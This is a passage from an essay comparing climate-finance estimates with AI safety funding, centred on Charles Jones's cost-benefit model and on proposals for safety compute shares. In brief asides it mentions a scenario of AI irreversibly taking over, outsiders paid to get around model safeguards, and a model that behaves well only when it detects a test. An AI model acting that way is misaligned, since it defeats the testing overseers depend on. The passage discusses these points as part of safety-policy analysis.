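The usual reply is that somebody still has to raise the full amount upfront. A gas power station is fairly cheap to build, and its owner pays for fuel as it runs. A solar farm has no fuel bill, but nearly all of its costs come before it produces any electricity. A country that can't borrow the money can't build the solar farm, even if it would be cheaper over its lifetime.

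Suppose a solar farm costs $40 million more to build than a gas plant of the same output but saves $5 million a year for twenty years. For a company that can borrow at 4 percent, those savings are worth about $68 million today, so the solar farm is the better choice. If only the interest rate changes, to 12 percent, the savings are worth about $37 million and the gas plant is the better choice.

This is a practical problem for many poorer countries. Abraham and colleagues report that advanced economies and China account for around 80 percent of climate finance, and that since 2019 about 90 percent of private climate money has stayed in its country of origin. Cheap European capital, for example, mostly isn't funding solar farms in Africa. Abraham and colleagues estimate that emerging and developing economies will need $1.3 trillion a year in clean energy investment by 2035, including $375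 billion from investors who take an ownership stake and therefore share the risk.

The Economist and its critics are therefore measuring different things. Incremental cost better measures what the world gives up by cutting emissions, so it is more useful to a government deciding whether climate policy is worth it. Gross investment better measures how much banks, companies and governments have to finance, and is more useful to a development bank planning its lending.

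A donor can't use either of them directly, but the financing problem may create good opportunities. Abraham and colleagues cite an analysis of over 70 projects in emerging and developing economies, which found that each dollar of "catalytic equity" could mobilise about $30 of total project spending. Catalytic equity is money from an investor who agrees to absorb early losses, which makes a project safe enough for others to join. The ratio would be impressive if the other investors would otherwise have stayed away, but if half of them would have invested anyway, each dollar brought in closer to $15.

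### What a 1.5°C need means once warming passes 1.5°C

The figure of $7.8 trillion a year is the cost of meeting a 1.5°C target, but UNEP now says the world can't avoid going above 1.5°C. Scientists expect long-term warming to pass that level near the end of the decade.

A 1.5°C target could still be met if it refers to warming at the end of the century, as CPI's does. Warming could pass 1.5°C, peak and then fall, provided that people eventually remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit. The funding need is then the cost of following that path. If the target is never to pass 1.5°C, no amount of money will achieve it, so there is no funding need to divide present spending by.

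Each year of low spending also raises the annual need in later years because, according to Climate Policy Initiative, the world has to make up for missed investment. At $7.8 trillion a year, the need for the six years from 2025 to 2030 comes to $46.8 trillion. The world spent roughly $2 trillion in 2025, so it would have to invest the other $44.8 trillion over the next five years, or about $9 trillion a year. If spending stayed at $2 trillion a year, it would then cover 22 percent of the annual need instead of 26 percent.

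Even that calculation is too optimistic, because spending the money later doesn't undo the delay. A coal plant built in the meantime can run for decades, and replacing it early means scrapping a working plant. Much of the carbon dioxide it has emitted stays in the air for centuries unless someone pays to remove it. CPI's estimates leave out the shortfall from before 2024, so they may understate the cost of returning to 1.5°C.

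Governments can still use a funding need based on 1.5°C to see how much faster they would have to invest to meet the goal they set in the Paris Agreement. But changing the target wouldn't change what a donor's dollar achieves. Avoiding a tonne of emissions will still reduce warming after the world passes 1.5°C, and will probably prevent slightly more damage than avoiding a tonne today, because most economists expect each extra tenth of a degree to do more harm as the world gets hotter.

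## A cost-benefit estimate of what AI safety warrants

The climate figures estimate the cost of meeting a temperature goal. For AI safety, the economist Charles Jones instead estimates how much spending is warranted. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he concludes that under most assumptions the United States should spend at least 1 percent of its GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, even if it places no value on future generations.

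Jones starts from the value US agencies put on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US GDP per head of about $85,000. He also points to Covid, which had a death rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, though Jones sees little reason to think this was the right amount.

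### The model

In the model, a person who cares only about their own life divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. AI may kill everyone at the end of a single period, which Jones usually sets at ten years. Spending more on safety leaves less for consumption now but improves the person's chance of surviving.

The person should keep adding to safety spending until the enjoyment lost with the last dollar equals the value of the extra chance of survival. Jones rearranges this condition into a simple form:

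s / (1 − s) = elasticity of risk × risk × value of remaining life

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety and 1 − s is the share left for consumption. The other terms are:

- **Elasticity of risk:** the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum. At that value, 1 percent more spending would reduce a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent.
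- **Risk:** the probability of extinction that remains at the chosen level of spending. Jones uses 1 percent.
- **Value of remaining life:** how many years of present consumption a person's future is worth to them. Dividing $10 million by average US consumption of $56,000 gives about 180.

Multiplying these gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so s is just under 1.8 percent of income. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called it "likely optimal" to spend at least that much. By March he had softened this to "could be optimal", although the numbers were the same.

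The elasticity of 0.01 describes the effect of a small increase in existing spending. One later summary of the paper wrongly states that the 0.01 means devoting the whole economy to AI safety would remove 1 percent of the risk.

The formula is harder to use than it looks because the elasticity and the remaining risk both change with spending. For the main results, Jones therefore assumes that half of the 1 percent risk can't be removed at any price, and that each year's worth of GDP spent halves the avoidable risk that remains. Spending one year's GDP would then lower the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and spending a second would lower it to 0.625 percent.

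### Results

With these inputs, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP and reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one input at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal spending, share of annual GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
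| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is avoidable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The last row adds as many future people as are alive today. It values each future person's life at twice that of a present adult, who has already lived about half their life.

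Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the avoidable share from none to all of it, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the simulations, zero in 33.1 percent, and in between in fewer than 2 percent, so it was usually either large or zero. When Jones let the risk go as high as 10 percent, average optimal spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of simulations in which it was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

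The abstract of the Jones chapter published later in 2025 keeps the 1 percent conclusion. In a Stanford article, Gilson (2026) gives the same average of just over 8 percent and puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson he couldn't say exactly what the right number was, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### When the model gives zero

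Jones's approximate test for whether any spending is warranted multiplies three numbers: the share of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, the number of years until the danger, and the value of removing all the avoidable risk. If the result is below one, warranted spending is zero, because even the first dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit.

In the baseline case, a person who survives the ten years has a future worth about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for ageing and discounting. Removing the avoidable 0.5 percent risk is therefore worth 0.6 years of consumption. The test gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above one. If only a fifth as much of the risk were avoidable, or if the money were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the person should spend nothing. The same would be true if the initial risk were 0.1 percent.

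A zero can therefore mean that AI is fairly safe, or that it is dangerous and money does little to help.

### Ten years of costs

The baseline result looks wrong when converted to dollars. Someone with an income of $85,000 who spends 15.8 percent of it would pay about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. In return, their risk of dying would fall by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 to them, about a quarter of what they would spend.

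The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 draft. Jones treats ten years as a single period when calculating how much safety the spending buys, but measures the value of life in single years of consumption. The benefit of ten years' spending is therefore compared with the cost of one year's. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of consumption.

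Correcting this makes the benefits a tenth as large relative to the costs. With a 1 percent risk and Jones's other baseline inputs, the first dollar brings about 42 cents of benefit, so warranted spending is zero. Most of the 10 million simulations would also give zero, since none of them uses a risk above 2 percent. The rough estimate of 1.8 percent also becomes 0.18 percent a year if people keep spending for a decade.

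After the correction, large spending is still warranted if the risk is higher. A 5 percent risk warrants spending 8.3 percent of GDP a year, and a 10 percent risk warrants 15.8 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. Someone who accepts those estimates and Jones's other inputs can still reach his conclusion, but the baseline risk of 1 percent that he presents as the cautious case is too low to support it.

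In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, presented at a 2025 economics meeting, Lashkari questioned how far to trust the survey. Experts can be overconfident, and their answers may depend on how a question is framed. The slides also quote a critic who regarded the survey as part of a "well-funded panic campaign". If the survey were biased, the higher estimates would have less support, but that wouldn't show that the risk is low.

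### What the money would achieve

The weakest input is the share of avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. Jones uses a baseline of 50 percent, and in his simulations he treats every value from 0 to 99 percent as equally likely, but he offers no data for either choice. He puts a question mark beside the 0.01 in his rough formula, and Lashkari's slides have two.

A wide range is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but it still reflects a view of how much spending would help. This one gives roughly even odds that spending a year's GDP would remove more than half of the avoidable risk, and less than a one-in-six chance that it would remove under 15 percent. Someone who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a very advanced AI might reverse those odds.

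The first column of results below uses Jones's own accounting and his 1 percent risk. The same figures apply to a 10 percent risk after correcting for ten years of costs.

| Share of avoidable risk removed by a year's GDP | Optimal spending, share of annual GDP | Share of avoidable risk removed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 7.2% | 15% |
| 50% | 15.8% | 67% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 87% |
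| 99% | 6.9% | 96% |

Recommended spending drops to zero when spending a year's GDP on safety would remove less than about 15 percent of the avoidable risk. It also falls when safety work is very effective, because less money is needed. A recommendation to spend about 7 percent of GDP could therefore mean either that safety work is barely worth paying for or that it would remove nearly all of the avoidable risk.

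Jones's curve also assumes that spending never makes things worse. One commenter on the paper feared that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, because people who work on AI risk already accuse each other of increasing it. For example, a government could spend the money on research that makes AI more capable and label it safety research.

Gan is more specific about what a lab would give up. In one scenario, a lab moves computing power from customers to safety research, and customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received while AI was advancing to the level of top human experts. The shift cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. These are reductions of about a third and over two fifths. But Gan's scenario isn't based on measured returns, so it can't supply the evidence that Jones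 lacks.

### Warranted spending and the cost of making AI safe

Spending Jones's 15.8 percent of GDP would still leave two thirds of the original risk, mostly because he assumes that half of it is unavoidable. Aiming for a specific level of risk would give a different figure. On his baseline curve, reducing the risk to 0.6 percent would take about 23 percent of GDP a year for ten years, and no amount of money would reduce it to 0.4 percent.

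Spending at the rough 1.8 percent estimate would achieve even less. That is about $560 billion a year, over 5,000 times one estimate of current global spending, about $100 million. If the elasticity stayed at 0.01 throughout, the increase would remove only about 8 percent of the risk.

The model also treats safety spending as a single sum, without separating the money for researchers, computers and regulators. At 15.8 percent of GDP, the United States would spend nearly $5 trillion a year. For comparison, Lashkari puts present AI investment at about 1 percent of US GDP and spending on preventing climate change at 0.6 to 1.2 percent. Existing AI safety organisations could not absorb several trillion dollars next year, so usable funding must be far below Jones's figure.

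Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how fast AI develops. Some of their cost might therefore be lost benefits rather than spending. If a government makes labs delay a dangerous model by a year, society may lose a year of new medicines and other benefits, but hardly any of that loss will appear in a safety budget. Jones takes AI development as given and asks only how much to spend on reducing its risks.

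### Other economic estimates

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach even larger figures. They estimate what share of its consumption humanity would give up every year, forever, to eliminate the danger from an AI that could also make everyone extremely rich. Humanity would give up 87.5 percent to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, and at least 10 percent to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction and another 1 percent chance of extinction fifty years later.

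The 87.5 percent figure assumes that consumption would otherwise grow by 30 percent a year. At that rate, giving up seven eighths of consumption only sets people back about seven years. The results depend heavily on how quickly people lose interest in extra wealth. If they lost interest faster than this version assumes, they would give up nearly everything to stay alive, or prefer not to build the AI at all.

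Growiec and Prettner infer that the world is investing far too little in AI safety, but they calculate the most that people would pay for guaranteed safety, which no one offers. A patient willing to pay $200,000 for a certain cure shouldn't necessarily spend that much on a drug that probably won't work. Jones at least tries to account for how effectively safety spending reduces the risk.

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, though they don't give a budget for AI. They think such analysis is a better basis for policy in a democracy than the interests of all future generations, which could justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

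*Existential AI risk*, Chevalier's (2025) published comment on Jones, accepts the conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk, but doubts that governments value protection from extinction as highly as Jones assumes. Chevalier generously estimates that the United States will have spent $3 billion on asteroid defence over about ten years and cut the chance of an impact wiping out its population by 12 in a million. In a country of 340 million people, that saves about 4,000 lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each, whereas Jones's method would justify paying $7.5 million per life. Putting the lower value into Jones's baseline gives zero spending on AI safety, even before correcting the costs.

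Low spending on asteroid defence may be a mistake rather than a sign of what people want. In a survey Chevalier cites, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on it. People may struggle to judge very small probabilities, and each country benefits from protection that others pay for. Free-riding could be worse with AI, because countries make money by developing it and one could gain by speeding up if another slows down.

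*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), by the economists behind the 87.5 percent figure, argues that when people think humanity may soon die out, they care less about the future and have less reason to invest in it, including in preventing extinction. This may also help explain why societies spend too little on catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show how much they should spend.

### Adding concern for other people

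In Jones's baseline model, people are completely selfish, although governments do spend money on saving strangers. In a later extension, people divide their income between consumption, foreign aid that saves lives, and AI safety. The extension uses the amount they give in aid to estimate how much consumption they will sacrifice to save a stranger, then applies the same concern to the 8 billion people whom AI safety might protect.

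This raises the rough estimate from 1.8 percent of GDP to about 4 percent. The argument is that, to be consistent, a country that pays to save foreigners from malaria should also count them when deciding how much to pay to reduce the risk of extinction. Aid budgets are an imperfect guide to how much a country values foreign lives, because governments also give aid to win allies and support trade. To try to allow for this, the extension uses only the part of aid meant to save lives.

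The extension starts from Jones's 1.8 percent, so it has the same weaknesses. Concern for strangers makes a given reduction in risk more valuable, but it isn't evidence of how much risk the money would remove. If spending continues for ten years, the 4 percent also falls to about 0.4 percent.

### The claim that AI safety is underfunded a thousandfold

*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an EA Forum post from October 2025, used Jones's results to calculate a shortfall. Three OOMs, or orders of magnitude, are a factor of 1,000. The post gives Jones's recommendation as 1 to 8 percent of US GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year. Global AI safety spending was just over $100 million in 2024, so the post concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much.

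The upper figure is too low for the post's own range, since $1.5 trillion is only about 5 percent of US GDP. More seriously, the multiple is right only if the estimate of optimal spending is right. If warranted spending is 0.18 percent of GDP, present spending is too low by a factor of more than 500. If warranted spending is zero, as in the corrected result for Jones's baseline, AI safety isn't underfunded by this measure.

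A commenter on the post objected that the same money would save far more lives, and more reliably, if it went to global health. Charities recommended by GiveWell save lives for about $5,000 each, the commenter said, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million Jones uses. Impatient_Longtermist agreed but said that Jones was trying to show policymakers that AI safety passes their own tests, not comparing charities. In this account, that is why Jones used values that governments already accept and counted only American lives over the next couple of decades.

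The $10 million is the most that a US agency would normally pay to save a life, while the $5,000 is what it costs a good charity to save one. Similarly, a family might be willing to pay $1,000 for clean water that costs them $2, which doesn't make the water a bad buy. The useful comparison is between the $5,000 and the cost of saving a life through AI safety.

Jones's paper contains two very different answers to that. On his main curve, spending the first year's GDP, about $31 trillion, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. If this protects all 8 billion people, it saves 20 million lives on average, at about $1.55 million each, which is over 300 times what GiveWell's charities spend to save a life.

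The rough formula makes AI safety look far cheaper. Suppose the elasticity of 0.01 applies at present spending of $100 million a year. Raising spending by 1 percent for ten years costs $10 million and reduces a 1 percent risk by one in a million. That saves 8,000 lives on average, at $1,250 each, which would make AI safety four times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities.

Both calculations use the same risk and number of people, but their results differ by a factor of about 1,200. This is mainly because the rough formula gives very high returns to the first few million dollars, while on the main curve the first million achieves hardly more than the thousandth million. The earlier evidence that research has roughly logarithmic returns supports the shape of the rough formula, but doesn't show whether its elasticity of 0.01 is right. If the true elasticity were 0.001, each life saved would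 cost $12,500 and the bednets would be the better buy.

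## Why AI safety has no costed plan, and what is used instead

Jones estimated how much spending on AI safety is warranted, but there is no accepted estimate of the cost of reaching an AI safety goal, as there is for limiting global warming to 1.5°C. People estimating how much the field needs therefore use substitutes, such as a fixed share of research budgets or a count of good projects that went unfunded.

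### Why the cost is hard to state

A target has to be chosen before it can be costed, and people who work on AI risk haven't agreed on one. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a research group headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, discusses how much risk the US government should allow. In its worked example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent chance that AI takes over irreversibly. Regulation reduces this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three leading companies, each could run a risk of about 1 percent a month.

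US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI Futures Project's threshold for AI is about 14,000 times looser per hour. The organisation acknowledges that this is enormously high and offers it only as an example. But a plan to meet that threshold would require very different work, all of which would have to be costed, from a plan to make AI as safe as flying.

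*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over the development of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can. It recommends planning from the start for the world that would follow, and continuously checking whether the project is on track to control systems more intelligent than humans. If it isn't, the paper says, the government should be able to abandon rapid development. This plan has no single cost because it could end either in success or in giving up.

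Nobody knows how hard the technical problem is. AI Futures Project describes itself as highly uncertain about it. Existing methods might work on much more capable systems after modest improvements, or it might be impossible to control a system smarter than its makers. If it is impossible, no research budget would be large enough, and the money would have to go towards stopping anyone from building such a system.

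Much of what AI safety needs doesn't exist yet, so it has no price to look up, as a wind turbine does. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) shows how hard it is to predict progress even on a small, well-defined problem. Anthropic pays hundreds of outsiders to find ways around its models' safeguards. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of building an internal method that would do at least as well as all of them combined, for the safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had a technical approach in mind but only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027. It finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. If a company can't predict the schedule of a project like this, it can hardly predict the cost of controlling AI that is smarter than people.

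The amount of work needed also grows as AI improves. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that methods that work on today's models may not work on tomorrow's. A monitoring system that catches misbehaving AI agents in 2026 may well need replacing by 2030, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided in 2026 doesn't have to be avoided again. The annual cost of safety could therefore rise even while researchers make steady progress.

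AI safety is short of time as well as money. In Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*, an Anthropic cofounder argues that making powerful AI safe could take time, and that the world should have the option to slow or pause development to allow for it. A research team can do more with $1 billion in five years than in six months, especially if each experiment depends on the results of the last.

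Slowing AI development requires agreement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might prefer that all of them slow down but would fall behind if it did so alone. Governments face the same problem. Semafor reports that AI Futures Project wants the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in the most advanced AI research. Donors can pay for negotiators and for research on how to verify a deal, but they can't make either government sign it.

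More money doesn't immediately produce more skilled people or computing power. Few people work on AI safety, and a new researcher may need years of training. Some safety research also needs a lot of computing power, and a lab that uses its chips for this research gives up other uses of them, as in Gan's model.

### An example with three possible costs

Suppose experts think that making AI safe will cost $1 billion, $30 billion or $1 trillion, and consider each equally likely. The world has spent $1 billion so far. For simplicity, suppose also that progress is proportional to spending until the problem is solved.

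| True cost | Coverage ratio | Share of the problem solved by another $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 100% | None, because it is already solved |
| $30 billion | 3.3% | 0.0033% |
| $1 trillion | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The average of the three coverage ratios is about 34 percent, but $1 billion covers only 0.3 percent of the average cost, which is about $344 billion. A campaigner could use the same estimates to say either that AI safety has a third of the money it needs or that it has almost none.

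The average coverage ratio is 34 percent almost entirely because the problem might be cheap to solve. Spending is 0.3 percent of the average cost because that average comes almost entirely from the chance that the problem is expensive. If the worst case were $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the average coverage ratio would still be 34 percent, but spending would fall to 0.03 percent of the average cost.

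A donor would learn little from either average. Another $1 million does nothing if the true cost is $1 billion, and very little if it is $1 trillion. About 97 percent of the expected benefit comes from the possibility that the cost is $30 billion, and that possibility barely affects either average.

If the world had spent $900 million instead of $1 billion, the average coverage ratio would be only slightly lower, at 31 percent instead of 34. But in the cheapest case the problem would not yet be solved, and another $1 million would solve 0.1 percent of it. Averaged over all three cases, the next $1 million would do about 30 times as much good as it would after $1 billion of spending.

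Publishing all three costs with their probabilities would be more useful, and would also show donors how much they could gain by finding out which is right. A foundation about to add $5 billion would waste all of it if the true cost was $1 billion, so it should be willing to pay a few million for research that could rule that out.

### A fixed share of research budgets

One way to avoid estimating the total cost is to ask companies and governments to devote a set share of their AI research to safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It calls on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The dangers it addresses include social and economic harm, malicious use and the loss of human control over autonomous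 AI, according to the press release in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*.

A third is a round number, not the total cost of a list of projects. An advantage of the rule is that safety spending rises automatically when companies spend more on making AI powerful. But the amount doesn't depend on how hard the safety work is. A company with a $9 billion research budget would owe $3 billion whether controlling its models cost $1 billion or $30 billion. If it then halved its research budget, it would owe half as much, even though the models it had already released would be just as dangerous.

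Also in 2023, as Gan recounts, OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured up to then, over four years, to research on controlling superintelligent AI. Because this was a share of a fixed amount, it would shrink relative to the company's total as that grew. If computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, the same chips would be less than 0.1 percent of the total after four years. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team in charge of the research.

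AI Futures Project more recently proposed that companies start by using about 5 percent of their computing power for safety research whose code and results they publish, and later raise this to, for example, 25 percent. At that stage, 70 percent would go to outside customers and 5 percent to making AI more capable. The aim is to slow capability progress and increase safety research while letting companies keep earning money. The group recommends starting low in case companies effectively use the whole safety share for capability research.

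Anthropic has published a figure for what it does now. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate for one week in July 2026. It isn't directly comparable with the proposals because they are shares of different things:

| | Safety's share | Share of what | Safety as a share of research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 13–20 July 2026 | 6% | Computing power for AI research | 6% |
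| One-third proposal | 33% | AI research budgets | 33%, if computing follows the budget |
| 25 percent proposal | 25% | All computing power | 83% |

The last figure is high because only 30 percent of computing power would go to research of any kind, and 25 of those 30 percentage points would go to safety. On a like-for-like basis, Anthropic's 6 percent gives a coverage ratio of about 7 percent. Dividing it by 25 percent, which is a share of all computing power, would give 24 percent. Against the one-third proposal, the ratio is 18 percent, although that proposal also counts work on ethical use.

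All of these ratios depend on what counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it safer and more useful. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for deciding which computing counts as capability work. They consider the boundary too fuzzy to classify exactly and prefer overcounting capability work to undercounting it, partly because companies could relabel their work to evade a limit. A lab that followed their rules might therefore report a smaller safety share than one that used its own definition.

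AI Futures Project would make companies publish the work, which would avoid most of the argument over definitions. A company that used its safety allocation to make AI more capable would then pay the full cost while its competitors shared the benefits. However, companies might keep their best models and code out of the experiments to avoid revealing them, which could make the research less relevant to the systems people are worried about.

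Gan offers some support for fixed shares. In Gan's model, a regulator that must commit to a constant share before knowing how safety research works does nearly as well as one that knows in advance, as long as safety work doesn't also advance capability. If this result holds in practice, governments could set a reasonable share without first estimating what AI safety would cost. But Gan tested only a limited set of assumptions about how safety research works, and safety research often does make AI more capable, so the result leaves out many cases.

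IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional rule instead of a fixed share. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that research to safety, to protecting society from the effects of AI, or to spreading the use of existing AI. IFP argues that the case for slowing down would look very different if AI systems took over most AI research and this created serious risks. Under this rule, the safety spending required could be low for years and then jump within months, so a single annual figure would be misleading.

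### Good projects left unfunded

Funders are more likely to point to good projects that they couldn't pay for. This is evidence about usable funding.

This evidence needs a lot of interpretation, as the first round of the Alignment Project shows. AISI runs the project with partners including OpenAI and Microsoft to fund research on making AI do what people intend. The round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is at most 7.5 percent of the applications but 59 percent of the shortlist.

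The higher figure is probably closer to the share of good projects that got money, because AISI had already judged every application on criteria such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. Grants were for up to £1 million, so funding the other 41 shortlisted projects would have cost at most £41 million. That is a lot for a £27 million programme but tiny compared with the budgets of leading AI companies. Some of the 41 may have missed out because reviewers found weaknesses in their full proposals.

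A grant call also attracts only the projects that people think it might fund. Someone who needs £100 million to build a laboratory won't apply to a programme with a £1 million limit. Other researchers may not apply because they can't leave their jobs for a grant that lasts a year or two. So even if AISI had funded every good proposal it received, the field might have been able to use much more money.

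AISI originally said that applications for a second round of the Alignment Project would open in the summer. According to the programme's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. The number of good projects probably didn't fall when the second round was dropped, but a funding gap measured only by rejected applications would now be zero.

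AI safety may soon have more money than it can spend effectively. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, asks how much new money could reach the field over the next decade and how much of it the field could use well. The post starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that donors have around $370 billion in philanthropic assets and could spend $37–100 billion a year. That estimate uses a broad definition that isn't limited to AI safety. If a tenth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.7 billion a year, about 37 times the roughly $100 million spent in 2024.

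Some people in the field doubt that research could absorb billions of dollars, because too few people are qualified to do it. They argue for spending more on political work, since AI companies can ignore a new safety technique unless the law requires them to use it. If they are right, research and political work could use very different amounts of additional money, and a donor would learn more from a separate figure for each than from one total.

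### Comparisons with other industries

People often compare AI with industries where mistakes can kill. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, likens it to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and argues for regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, advanced models would have to pass technical tests, and the government could block or reverse a release that threatened public safety.

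Even in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, it is hard to measure what share of costs goes to safety, and so hard to apply that share to AI, because the same things often serve several purposes. A second engine helps an aeroplane climb and also keeps it flying if the other engine fails. The coolant in a nuclear reactor carries heat to the turbines and stops the fuel from melting. A drug trial tests both whether a medicine works and whether it harms people. An accountant could count all, half or none of these costs as safety spending.

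Even if the exact share of their budgets that aircraft makers spend on safety were known, it would be a poor guide to what AI companies need to spend. Aircraft makers have had more than a century of crashes to learn from and know most of the ways an aeroplane can fail. If they spent 20 percent of their budgets on safety, that would be the cost of applying existing knowledge, whereas AI companies still have to discover much of what they need to know.

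Amodei's comparison with aviation is more useful for deciding what to cost. Aviation regulators set a limit on the chance of catastrophic failure, and manufacturers must spend enough to meet it. The regulators don't require them to spend a fifth of their money on safety. If an AI regulator set a similar limit, companies would have a specific target whose cost they could estimate.

### Budgets for public and international programmes

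Another option is to use the budget of an actual or proposed research programme. In October 2026, for example, Nvidia promised $250 million of computing power over five years for AI safety research in Britain. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that the computing power would come through Nvidia's own cloud partners and that the parties hadn't agreed any details. The promise is worth $50 million a year, half the estimate above of world spending on AI safety in 2024.

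The $50 million of computing a year is what Nvidia offered, not an estimate of what British researchers need, and a laboratory can't use computing to pay staff. If a team needs $2 million for researchers and $1 million for computing, a gift of $3 million in computing gives it three times the computing it needs and no money for researchers.

Several proposals for international programmes draw on earlier projects. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents for countries working together on AI. It argues that a partnership would preserve its members' sovereignty and give them more influence over how the world governs AI. CERN costs more than $1 billion a year, but that figure is a poor guide to the cost of AI safety. It covers running particle accelerators,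 and a multinational AI programme would probably spend much of its money on building AI rather than making it safe.

The Manhattan Project is another popular comparison. It cost $21–23 billion in 2018 dollars, but less than 4 percent of that went on research and development. Most of the rest paid for building and running the plants that made the material for the first atomic bombs. An estimate of what a crash programme of AI safety research might cost would therefore be more than 25 times higher if it were based on the project's total rather than its research budget. Neither figure shows how hard AI safety is, because both come from solving a different problem.

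### The reply that climate costs were once guesses too

Supporters of an AI safety cost estimate can reply that climate cost estimates also began as rough guesses. In 2006 the World Bank put the cost of adaptation in developing countries at $9–41 billion a year. It assumed that a certain share of investment was sensitive to the climate and added 10 to 20 percent to protect that share. UNEP's current estimate of $305 billion is more than seven times the top of that range, and inflation explains only a small part of the difference. Though imprecise, the early figure gave researchers something to criticise and improve.

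Climate plans also depend on technologies that nobody has yet used on a large scale. Some scenarios for returning to 1.5°C involve removing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. Removing 5 billion tonnes a year would cost $500 billion a year at $100 a tonne and $3 trillion a year at $600 a tonne, and nobody knows which price is closer to the eventual one.

The reply is a good answer to the claim that AI safety is too uncertain to cost at all, but AI safety has no unit equivalent to a tonne of captured carbon. Engineers can build a small carbon removal plant, measure how many tonnes it captures, and use the result to estimate the price of a larger one. The price may fall or rise as they build more, but they can still measure the output in tonnes. An AI company can measure how often its current model disobeys instructions, but this may be weak evidence about a more capable model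 that behaves well only when it detects a test.

An AI safety estimate could reasonably start with the parts that resemble climate costs. Companies can look up or estimate from experience what it costs to guard a data centre, employ inspectors and run known tests on each new model. The estimate for discovering how to control much more capable systems would have to remain a wide range until researchers understand the problem better.

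### What a usable costing would have to specify

To produce a usable cost estimate, planners would first need to define which AI systems it covers and what harm the spending is meant to prevent. "Make AI safe" is too vague to cost, but "keep the risk of AI escaping human control below 1 percent a month at companies that have automated their own programming" is closer. The goal would also need a deadline and a way to check success. Anthropic's 2026 goal had both, and the company could check success by comparing its own method with what outsiders had found.

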